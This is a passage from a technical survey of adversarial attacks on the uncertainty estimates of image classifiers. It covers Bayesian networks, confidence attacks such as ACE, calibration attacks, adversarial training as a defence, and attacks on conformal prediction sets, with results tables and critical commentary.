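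| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.31 | 31.92 | 28.89 |
| FashionMNIST | PSVI | 62.03 | 30.68 | 24.92 |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 69.59 | 30.94 | 24.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 76.97 | 22.85 | 19.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | PSVI | 82.38 | 19.78 | 19.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 85.16 | 20.82 | 20.09 |

The group also tested a mix in which random noise, with a standard deviation equal to the budget, replaced the attack. All the scores stayed above 97%, so large changes to the image don't disrupt the pipeline unless someone designs them to.

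On CIFAR-10, PGD+ reduced the scores of all three methods to about 20%. This is less than a tenth of the way from the worst possible score to the best, so the pipeline mostly discarded clean images and made predictions on attacked ones. Ordinary PGD lowered the scores nearly as much without using the uncertainty estimate, because with enough steps, raising the loss on one label usually makes the model confident in another.

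The second stage had the most effect where PGD had left some uncertainty. On MNIST, it lowered FSVI from 38.79% to 17.52% and PSVI from 35.28% to 20.28%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that all the methods failed, scoring quite close to the minimum. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST is an exception. It scored 60.16%, better than random rejection and nearly two thirds of the way up the range, although PGD had reduced its accuracy without rejection to 0.57%. Its average negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors, was 4.45 under PGD+, compared with at least 10 for the other three methods. On FashionMNIST it scored 41.30%, which is worse than random rejection.

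The MNIST result warrants caution because the network had only 100,000 parameters and the group trained it on 10,000 images to save memory. The paper also gives two figures for the network's accuracy on clean images, 99.26% in the main results and about 96% in the appendix. The group leaves open how robust larger networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would be.

The attack may also have been too weak in this case. The group used only gradient attacks because those had broken every network, but this is less clearly true of rejection here than of accuracy. A longer second stage, more networks per step or alternating between the two goals might lower the 60.16%.

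Better inference did not clearly improve robustness among the three approximate methods. The paper describes FSVI as more robust than PSVI and dropout on ResNet-18 under strong attacks, but their PGD+ scores on CIFAR-10 differ by less than half a point, and the margins of error are about as large or larger. On MNIST, FSVI had the lowest PGD+ score.

PGD+ was not always the stronger attack, either. Against dropout on MNIST it left 27.33%, while PGD left 24.58%. The margins of error are 1.8 and 1.2 points, so chance may account for some of the gap. An average can also hide images on which the weaker attack did better, so an evaluator should keep the worst result for each image. For a pipeline with rejection, the worst result is the misclassified version with the lowest uncertainty among the original image, the PGD result and the PGD+ result. This takes little extra computation, because PGD+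 already produces an ordinary PGD result at step 40. If the pipeline is random, the evaluator should choose the worst result with one set of sampled networks and measure it with another, so that a lucky draw doesn't count as a success.

### Images from another dataset

Bayesian neural networks are also commonly used to detect inputs unlike anything in their training data. A network trained on digits should be uncertain about a picture of a shoe and reject it. Feng and colleagues call this semantic shift detection, and it was the third task they attacked.

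Each model received half normal images and half images from a different dataset. The other dataset was FashionMNIST for the MNIST models, MNIST for the FashionMNIST models, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, for the CIFAR-10 models. Images from the other dataset belong to none of the model's classes, so the pipeline makes an error whenever it accepts one. Accuracy again starts at 50%, and the same range of 15.3% to 84.7% applies.

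This attack needs only one stage because any label the model gives a foreign image is wrong. The group lowered the uncertainty of the foreign images with FGSM or 40 steps of PGD and did not change the normal images. The table again shows average selective accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.92 | 61.02 | 47.16 |
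| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.88 | 55.22 | 20.01 |
| MNIST | PSVI | 83.92 | 48.21 | 18.03 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 84.10 | 60.00 | 15.45 |
| FashionMNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 77.57 | 61.90 | 45.14 |
| FashionMNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.14 | 40.52 | 21.40 |
| FashionMNIST | PSVI | 75.26 | 46.54 | 16.81 |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 76.75 | 28.94 | 15.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.51 | 75.31 | 15.31 |
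| CIFAR-10 | PSVI | 79.16 | 72.97 | 15.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 80.54 | 78.15 | 15.24 |

Without an attack, the MNIST models scored about 84% out of a possible 84.7%. Under PGD, the CIFAR-10 models fell to exactly the minimum, 15.3%, because they rejected practically every normal image before the first house number. Scores can dip slightly below this minimum because the models also misclassify a few normal images. The paper gives the minimum as 12.5%, which makes these results look only close to the worst case, so the attack was more effective than the paper suggests.

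A pipeline that passes uncertain inputs to a person would then send the person the routine images and process the foreign ones automatically.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo held up better here too, but its scores of 47.16% and 45.14% were slightly worse than random rejection. FGSM had little effect on the CIFAR-10 models. The group considers FGSM too weak to make the models reject normal images first. However, it brought the score below 50% in four of the eleven cases, including FSVI on FashionMNIST, which fell to 28.94%.

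Arce and colleagues later reported a similar failure in a much smaller Bayesian network trained on MNIST, with images of the letters A to J as the out-of-distribution inputs. They attacked both groups, raising the network's entropy on the digits and lowering it on the letters. Lowering entropy was harder than raising it, but perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 nearly erased the difference between the two groups, and selective accuracy dropped sharply at every threshold.

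## Attacks that change only the uncertainty estimate

A joint attack has to get a wrong label past the pipeline's threshold, but an attacker can also do damage without changing any label. Every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, and a pipeline with selective prediction relies on the uncertainty estimate to flag them for review. An overconfidence attack lets those mistakes through unreviewed. An underconfidence attack can send so many correct answers to the reviewer that too little time is left for the doubtful cases.

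Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the example of a company that lends only to applicants whom its model confidently expects to repay. An attacker wants the company to make bad loans. Ordinary adversarial examples would lower the model's accuracy, which the company might notice. An attack on confidence alone leaves the accuracy over all applicants unchanged. The company could still notice the attack, though, because more of the loans it grants would default.

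An attack that changes only the uncertainty estimate also needs smaller perturbations than an attack on the label, because it doesn't have to push the input across a class boundary. It does some harm as soon as the model is more confident in one wrong prediction than in one correct one.

A wrong uncertainty estimate is harder to define than a wrong label, because there is no true value to compare it with. Ledda and colleagues count an attack as successful if it breaks the statistical link between the estimate and the chance of an error. They class overconfidence attacks, like attacks on the label, as violations of a system's integrity, and underconfidence attacks as violations of its availability, because people can no longer use its answers.

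### Making mistakes look certain

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), raises the model's confidence in its mistakes and lowers its confidence in its correct answers. Let κ(x) be the confidence score, which for a plain classifier is the softmax probability of the predicted label ŷ. The attack works as follows:

1. Compute η = sign(∇ₓκ(x)), which gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the confidence in ŷ.
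2. If ŷ is correct, set x′ = x − εη. If ŷ is wrong, set x′ = x + εη.
3. Run the model on x′. If the label is still ŷ, return x′.
4. Otherwise halve ε and go back to step 2. After 15 tries, return the original x.

Like FGSM, ACE computes the gradient only once. A white-box attacker takes it from the target model, while a black-box attacker takes it from an ensemble of other networks and queries the target only for its labels.

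In both settings, the attacker needs the true label for step 2, which is the method's main practical weakness. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's predictions instead. An attacker targeting the loan company could also ignore the true labels, raising the model's confidence in every approval and lowering it in every refusal.

Suppose a model makes five predictions. Four are correct, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and one is wrong, with a confidence of 0.60. A threshold of 0.65 accepts only the four correct predictions. If an attack swaps the last two confidences without changing the predictions, every threshold will reject a correct prediction or accept the wrong one.

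The experiments used ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main measure is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all acceptance rates. This is 100% minus the average selective accuracy used for Bayesian networks above. If a model gets a share e of all inputs wrong, random rejection gives an average of e. The worst possible ranking accepts all the mistakes first. By the same calculation as for the best selective accuracy, its average is

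e(1 − ln e)

The table combines these two reference points with the results that Galil and El-Yaniv report for softmax confidence. All figures are percentages.

| Network | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Random rejection | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0 | 43.7 | 26.9 | 55.5 | 24.0 | 58.2 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9 | 18.5 | 29.2 | 55.3 | 22.3 | 55.8 |
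| MobileNet V2 | 9.0 | 23.7 | 37.7 | 62.5 | 28.2 | 63.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 26.1 | 52.2 | 22.9 | 56.6 |
| VGG16 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 36.2 | 57.2 | 26.5 | 61.7 |

With white-box access and ε = 0.005, the attack makes every network's confidence ranking close to the worst possible. Almost all of the most confident fifth of EfficientNetB0's predictions are wrong, although its overall accuracy is still 77.67%. Even at ε = 0.0005, rejecting predictions by confidence works worse than rejecting them at random on all five networks.

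For pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness level. At ε = 0.005, the white-box attack's perturbations averaged only about half a level, because it kept halving ε to preserve the label. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so rounding would erase some of these changes if the attacker had to submit such a file.

The black-box results depend on how closely the substitute resembles the target. For these networks the substitute was an ensemble of ten ResNet50s, which probably explains why the separate ResNet50 target did much worse than the others at ε = 0.005. At ε = 0.05 the black-box attack made all five networks do worse than random rejection.

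Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked three more complex pipelines, including deep ensembles. The ensembles resisted the attack better than single networks, but mainly when the allowed perturbation (ε) was smallest. With white-box access and ε = 0.0005, the attack raised the average error rate of an ensemble of ten ResNet50s from 6.3% to 13.4%, compared with 26.9% for a single network. At ε = 0.005, the ensemble's rate reached 51.1%.

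Galil and El-Yaniv tried two gradients against Monte Carlo dropout. One came from the entropy that the pipeline uses, computed over many dropout passes, and the other from the softmax probability in a single pass with dropout off. At larger budgets, the softmax gradient did much more damage. On MobileNet V2 with 30 passes, it raised the average error rate from 9.5% to 62.3%. The same happened when the pipeline used variance instead of entropy. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the softmax score lets the attack act more directly on the distance to the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner similarly found that attacking the dropout detector's variance formula mostly failed, while attacking the class scores worked.

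The third pipeline, SelectiveNet, trains a separate output to decide which inputs to accept. On CIFAR-10, with the accepted share held at 64.8%, a ResNet18 version got 0.12% of its accepted predictions wrong. Attacking the selector output at ε = 0.005 raised this error rate to 7.5%, and attacking the softmax score raised it to 7.96%. The second figure is nearly the maximum possible, because the network misclassifies 5.17% of all images, and accepting every misclassified image would give an error rate of 5.17/64.8, or 7.98%.

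### Three attacks on sampled networks

Ledda and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which predictions are correct and pushes every input the same way. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that solves

minimize γ · U(x + δ)

where U is the uncertainty estimate. With γ = 1 this is an overconfidence attack, and with γ = −1 it is an underconfidence attack. The 2023 paper implements only the first. Its three attacks apply to pipelines that average sampled networks, and each minimizes a different function of the predictions. Here p̄ is the average prediction again.

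| Attack | What it minimizes | Intended effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance | The variance of the sampled predictions | None |
| Automatic target | −log p̄_c, where c is the most probable wrong class | Changes it to c |
| Stabilizing | −log p̄_ŷ, where ŷ is the most probable class, right or wrong | Keeps it |

Feinman's dropout detector measures the variance. Ledda's group minimized the logarithm of this variance, which worked better in practice. When an attack uses only the sign of the gradient, the logarithm doesn't change the direction of a step, but it enlarges gradients that might otherwise round to zero.

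The automatic-target attack adapts Carlini and Wagner's method to attack that detector. The stabilizing attack drops the requirement that the predicted class be wrong, which greatly changes how the variance behaves during the search.

With two classes, the reason is easy to calculate. Let zₘ be the lead of the wrong class's logit over the correct one's in network m, and let p be the wrong class's probability at the average lead. If the leads differ only a little between networks, then

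variance of the probabilities ≈ [p(1 − p)]² · variance of the leads

At an average lead of −4, p is 0.018 and the factor in front is about 0.0003. At a lead of 0, p is 0.5 and the factor is 0.0625. At +4, the factor is back to about 0.0003. So even if the networks' logits differ by the same amount throughout, the variance rises 200-fold on the way to the boundary and falls again on the far side. An automatic-target attack has to cross this peak, and with a small budget it may stop near the top. A stabilizing attack starts on one side of the peak and moves away from it.

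The peak also affects which image an attack should keep. Attack software commonly saves an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, when the image has only just crossed the boundary and its uncertainty is near its highest. When Ledda's group instead saved the image with the lowest uncertainty estimate, the uncertainty fell steadily.

They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 steps of PGD, using 30 sampled networks in the attack and 100 to measure the result. The stabilizing attack generally lowered both variance and entropy the most. Neither it nor the minimum-variance attack reduced accuracy. (On a mix of normal and unfamiliar images, the stabilizing attack at ε = 8/255 made the pipelines reject the normal ones first.)

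Deep ensembles were the easiest target. From similar starting levels, their variance dropped to around 10⁻⁶ at ε = 8/255, while networks trained with dropout stayed around 10⁻⁴. The ensemble's networks stayed fixed throughout the attack, which could account for part of the gap. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles relatively resilient, but they compared ensembles with single networks and measured how well the confidence score still ranked the predictions, whereas Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout and measured the variance itself.

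### Distances and segmentation maps

Some pipelines estimate uncertainty from a single network. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) learns one central point, or centroid, for each class in the network's feature space. It predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to it as the uncertainty estimate. The stabilizing attack therefore just pulls the features towards the nearest centroid. (The paper writes this as minimizing a kernel function that is largest at the centroid, so an implementation has to maximize the kernel or minimize the distance.)

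Moving the features close to a wrong centroid both changes DUQ's label and lowers its uncertainty estimate, so an attack on the label needs no separate step for uncertainty. Ledda's group concluded that this makes DUQ less robust to joint attacks than pipelines that sample networks.

On unfamiliar images, larger budgets did not completely destroy DUQ's performance. The group suggests that the features of such images may be hard to move close to a centroid, but the attack settings may explain the result more simply. Ten steps of 0.001 can change a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, so an attack that starts from the original image could not have used most of a budget of 8/255.

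Segmentation is a harder case. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, such as "dog" or "background", and the pipeline maps the uncertainty across the image. An attack that minimizes the variance still leaves the outlines of objects uncertain, probably because the network has to switch classes abruptly there.

Ledda and colleagues got rid of the outlines by pushing every pixel towards one class, in what they call the Uniform Segmentation Target attack. The best target is usually the class that already covers most of the image, since the attack then has the fewest pixels to relabel. In their examples from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, pushing everything towards "background" at ε = 2/255 lowered both kinds of uncertainty across the image. Forcing wrong labels across the image did not lower the uncertainty as much.

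This attack also changes the predictions. If a scan shows a tumour, a map that confidently marks everything as background is wrong, so in such cases the attack amounts to a joint attack on accuracy and uncertainty.

### Attacks on calibration

Some users read a model's confidence as a probability instead of comparing it with a threshold. They need the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size.

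Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, describe four calibration attacks by Obadinma, Zhu and Guo. Two are the overconfidence and underconfidence attacks. The maximum miscalibration attack follows the same rule as ACE, raising confidence in wrong answers and lowering it in right ones. The random confidence attack sets a random target confidence for each input. It does less damage, but its confidences look more natural, so it is harder to notice.

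Take a two-class model that is right on 90 of 100 inputs and always 90% confident, and suppose that each attack reaches its goal without changing a label:

| Attack | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Underconfidence | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

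An overconfidence attack can't do much to the calibration of an accurate model, because the model's confidence was already high and mostly justified. The resulting calibration error can't exceed the model's error rate, here 10%. The attack can still seriously harm selective prediction, because the ten mistakes may be the ones the confidence threshold should have rejected.

### The case for adversarial training

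Ledda and Scodeller's group argues that nobody needs a special defence against these attacks, because adversarial training already protects the uncertainty estimate. To cover all the attacks at once, they measure how far an attacker can move the entropy of a given input in both directions. The overconfidence attack is the stabilizing attack. The underconfidence attack pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all c classes by minimizing

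−(1/c) Σₖ log pₖ

The uncertainty span is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacks reach. A model with a small span should resist ACE, the calibration attacks and attempts to disguise unfamiliar images, since all of these depend on moving the uncertainty up or down.

With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary. Adversarial training makes it harder to push an input across that boundary, so it should also make it harder to raise the entropy to its maximum.

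The lower end needs a different argument, since the lowest entropies lie far from the boundary. Consider a set of identical inputs, of which a share z belongs to class A and the rest to class B. With unlimited data, ordinary training makes the model give A a probability of z. In adversarial training, an attacker moves the model's probability by β away from the correct label, whichever that is. If α is the probability of A before the attack, the training loss is

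−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, α is 0.74. The adversarially trained model then has an entropy of 0.57, whereas an ordinarily trained model would have 0.33. Because the adversarially trained model is underconfident, an overconfidence attack must lower its entropy by more to reach any given threshold.

This theorem compares the two models before an attack, which is a weaker result than the group's claim requires. The attacker who lowers the probability of A by β when A is correct must also be able to raise it by β, because that is what the attack does when B is correct. The attacked probability of A can therefore reach

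α + β = z + 2β(1 − z)

which is never below z. In the example it is 0.94, so the attack can make the adversarially trained model more confident than the 0.9 that the data justify. If adversarial training helps, it does so by making β small. The higher starting entropy isn't enough.

The argument about the upper end also has a gap. A two-class model that gave the correct label a probability of 0.51 on every attacked input would have perfect robust accuracy, yet its entropy would be almost as high as possible. High robust accuracy limits the uncertainty only if attacked inputs also stay some distance from the decision boundary.

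The group acknowledges that the theory covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. The theory also covers only the entropy of single networks, not disagreement between sampled networks.

### Testing the argument on trained models

The group then tested 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models: 15 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and 8 for ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Each attack ran for 150 steps on 8,000 images. The table shows a selection, with the paper's labels for the networks. The last two columns give accuracy minus average confidence, so a positive number means that the model is underconfident. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but its results follow this convention.)

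| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average span | Gap before attack | Gap after overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| C13, WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 67.7% | 0.347 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| C1, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| C14, WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
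| I8, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| I1, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | −0.20 |

The maximum entropy is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand, so the attacks moved entropy through a limited part of its range. Another CIFAR-10 network had a span of only 0.149. The group marks that result as unreliable because the network's design tends to mask gradients, and a failed gradient attack would also produce a small span.

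Part of the apparent protection comes from models that are rarely confident about anything. C13 is right on 92% of clean images, but its average confidence is only about 60%. The overconfidence attack brought confidence closer to accuracy for C13 and for 13 of the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks. Low confidence provides some robustness, but even without an attack, a user must either reject more correct answers or set a looser threshold that lets more mistakes through.

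Robust accuracy doesn't reliably predict the span. C14 has higher robust accuracy than C2, yet its span is nearly three times as large. Overconfidence attacks on images from classes absent from C14's training data tended to make the model more certain about them than about normal images, despite the paper's conclusion that such attacks don't completely break robust models.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained ones only for segmentation, not for classification. At ε = 8/255 on PASCAL VOC, the average span was 2.64 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, out of a maximum of about 3.04. The two networks also have different architectures, so adversarial training may not explain all of the difference. The Uniform Segmentation Target attack could backfire on the adversarially trained network by raising the uncertainty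 when it failed to change the labels, so the group combined it with the stabilizing attack.

### Other evidence on the remedy

Galil and El-Yaniv had already tried ACE on an adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 and concluded that the training gave no significant protection. With white-box access and ε = 0.005, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 57.0%, compared with 55.3% without adversarial training. But at ε = 0.0005, adversarial training roughly halved the error rate, from 29.2% to 14.5%. The training method, AdvProp, was also a poor test of adversarial training as a defense, because its designers meant it to improve recognition of ordinary images.

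The span measures how far the entropy moves, whereas ACE's results indicate whether mistakes end up ranked above correct answers. A small span therefore doesn't guarantee a good ranking under attack. For example, if a cautious model gives a correct answer a confidence of 0.62 and a wrong one 0.55, lowering the first by 0.04 and raising the second by 0.04 reverses their order.

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), Arce and colleagues targeted uncertainty with an attack that raises the entropy of a Bayesian neural network's predictions. Their adversarially trained network did noticeably worse under this attack than the undefended one, and they suggest that the attack exploits weaknesses in the adversarially trained network's calibration. The figures below, for MNIST with an L2 budget of 2, are also consistent with a milder interpretation. A lower negative log-likelihood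 is better.

| Training | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: PGD | Accuracy: entropy attack | Negative log-likelihood: clean | Negative log-likelihood: entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 6% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| One-step attacks plus noise | 96% | 67% | 93% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 94% | 0.22 | 0.43 |

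Most of the gap between the first two rows existed before the attack. The entropy attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy by seven points and the adversarially trained network's by eight. The adversarial training was also weak, since it used only one-step attacks and the trained network kept just 14% accuracy against 50 steps of PGD. This result is therefore weak evidence about networks that actually resist attacks on their labels.

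The other two rows come closer to a fair test. Both networks withstood PGD much better, and the entropy attack lowered each one's accuracy by only three points, which fits Ledda and Scodeller's argument. But the log-likelihood of the network trained with noise worsened by 0.44, compared with 0.29 for the undefended network, so noise training did not better protect the quality of its probabilities. None of these figures measures the change in entropy.

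Two other studies give less direct evidence, because they used attacks aimed at the label. To correct the fall in uncertainty that such attacks often cause in CLIP, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* treats the model's class scores as parameters αₖ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The sum of the αₖ represents how much evidence the model has. With C classes, the model uncertainty is

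C / (Σₖ αₖ + C)

so it falls as the evidence grows. Instead of only pulling an attacked image towards its correct label, the method trains the whole distribution to stay calibrated under attack, including the amount of evidence. On CIFAR-10 it corrected the drop in uncertainty under AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack at ε = 1/255. An attacker who lowers the uncertainty on purpose would search for different images, so the result doesn't show how the method would fare against an overconfidence attack.

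*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* also combines adversarial training with evidence-based uncertainty, for selective classification, and its PGD evaluation leaves the same question open.

A more direct defence is to train on attacks against uncertainty. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest training with ACE or a range of smaller budgets, because ordinary adversarial training concentrates on large perturbations that change the label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo train on examples from their maximum miscalibration attack. Arce trained a network on a mixture of attacks, with entropy attacks making up a fifth of the training examples. Under the entropy attack, that network had the highest accuracy of the four in the table and the smallest rise in negative log-likelihood, but the other attacks in the mixture may be the reason.

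## Attacks on prediction sets

Some pipelines report uncertainty as a set of labels, called a prediction set, instead of a number. A set with one label indicates fairly low uncertainty, and larger sets indicate more. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true label with a stated probability, called the coverage, which is often 90%. An attacker can reduce the coverage by pushing the true label out of the set, or make the set less useful by filling it with wrong labels.

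### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction works with any trained classifier. It needs n labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and has three steps:

1. Give each calibration example a score that is high when the output fits the true label badly. A simple choice is s(x, y) = 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the classifier's probability for label y.
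2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. Here α is the error rate the user accepts, such as 0.1.
3. For a new input x, return every label k for which s(x, k) ≤ q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

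The resulting set C(x) satisfies

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

as long as the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier. A poor one has the same coverage but larger sets.

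An attack on the test input breaks the assumption. It raises the true label's score on the new image but doesn't change the calibration scores, so the new score tends to be higher than most of them.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that the guarantee is also only an average over all inputs. An attacker can therefore concentrate on inputs whose correct answers are easiest to push out of the prediction set. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions, then showed them the same questions along with unanimous wrong answers from other models. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. For a predictor that averaged four models, coverage fell to 76% overall, but from 87% to 47% on questions whose correct answer had only just qualified for the set.

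### Two attacks on one image

Suppose again that label 1 is correct and that a label needs a probability of at least 0.2.

| Image | Output | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 1, 2 |
| After an attack on coverage | (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) | 2 |
| After an attack on usefulness | (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) | 1, 2, 3 |

The attack on coverage leaves only one label in the prediction set, and that label is wrong. A user would take the single label as a sign of certainty, so the attack has the same effect as a joint attack on accuracy and uncertainty. The attack on usefulness keeps the true label in the set, and keeps it the most probable, but the set no longer excludes any label.

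An attack can change the top label without breaking coverage. The output (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) is a misclassification, but the prediction set still contains the true label, 1. To exclude it, the attacker has to get p₁ below 0.2. For this score, ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss optimizes the right objective, because the loss rises exactly when p₁ falls.

With a different score, it may not. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, describe a common alternative from adaptive prediction sets (APS). The score of label y is the total probability of all labels more probable than y, plus u · p_y, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Take a threshold of 0.9 and compare two attacked outputs:

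| Output | Cross-entropy loss | APS score of label 1 | Chance that label 1 drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.79, 0.09) | 2.12 | 0.79 + 0.12u | 8% |
| (0.15, 0.43, 0.42) | 1.90 | 0.85 + 0.15u | 67% |

The second output does far more damage than the first, despite its lower loss. An attack on APS has to make several wrong labels more probable than the true one.

Raising the entropy is also an unreliable way to enlarge a set. It works in the three-class example, where equal probabilities of 0.33 all exceed the threshold of 0.2. With ten classes, equal probabilities are 0.1 each, and the set is empty. At most five labels can reach 0.2 at once, so the attacker should aim for five labels near 0.2 and ignore the others.

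### An attack on set size

To enlarge sets by gradient ascent, an attacker needs a smooth version of the number of labels in the set. One option is

Σₖ sigmoid((fₖ(x′) − τ) / T)

where fₖ is the classifier's output for label k and τ is the value a label needs to enter. Each term is close to 1 for a label well above τ and close to 0 for one well below it. A smaller temperature T makes the count sharper.

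Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, assume that the attacker doesn't know α and therefore can't know τ. Their Optimal Size Attack, OPSA, replaces τ with the true label's own output and maximizes

Σₖ sigmoid((fₖ(x′) − f_y(x′)) / T)

This roughly counts the labels that rank at least as high as the true one. Any set that uses a threshold on f and contains the true label must also contain all of those labels. The search works like PGD from a random starting point.

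As a side effect of the substitution, each term equals pₖ / (pₖ + p_y) if f is the vector of logits and T = 1, as in the experiments. The table shows the result for the three earlier outputs, next to a smooth count that applies the real threshold of 0.2 to the probabilities, with T = 0.05.

| Output | Labels in the set | OPSA objective | Count with known threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 2 | 0.83 | 1.78 |
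| (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) | 1 | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) | 3 | 1.46 | 2.80 |

OPSA's objective is highest for the output that gives the smallest prediction set, so OPSA may act as an attack on coverage when the pipeline's threshold is fixed. A white-box attacker who knows the threshold should use it in the attack.

Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images. The threshold then adjusts to bring coverage back near 90%, which requires including many wrong labels if the true labels rank low. The results therefore measure only set size, given as the average number of labels per set on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for networks trained in six ways.

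| Adversarial training | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | OPSA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.07 | 5.77 | 7.29 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 2.66 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 3.95 | 5.40 |
| BETA-AT | 7.06 | 6.84 | 7.71 | 7.34 |
| OPSA-AT | 1.24 | 3.24 | 2.36 | 3.11 |

OPSA produced larger sets than PGD on five of the six networks, but on four of those the gain was between 0.03 and 0.22 labels. AutoAttack mostly did worse than both, probably because it stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. Some of the networks are also poor baselines. The PGD-trained network classified only 48% of clean images correctly, so its sets were large before any attack.

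The last row is the same paper's defence, which trains on OPSA's images and penalizes large sets. It had the smallest sets under every attack in the table, but each training epoch took about two and a half times as long as with PGD. On CIFAR-100, however, its sets under OPSA were barely smaller than those of TRADES, at 32.1 labels against 32.3.

### Attacking scores averaged over noise

Several robust versions of conformal prediction add random noise to the input and average the scores of the noisy copies. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, designed a version of PGD for classifiers of this kind. It maximizes

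−log( (1/m) Σᵢ p_y(x′ + δᵢ) )

where δ₁ to δₘ are random draws of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As with sampled networks, the attack averages the probabilities before it takes the logarithm. An earlier attack had averaged the logarithms and was not effective. Salman's group tried up to 128 draws per step in testing and found little benefit beyond that. They also tried a variant that needs no gradients from the network, but it was weak, probably because its estimates were too noisy.

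Smoothing guarantees that the label can't change within some L2 distance. At a distance of 0.5, training on the attack's images raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that were provably correct from 43% to 58%. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) uses the attack to test prediction sets and reports that it is stronger than ordinary PGD against smoothed scores.

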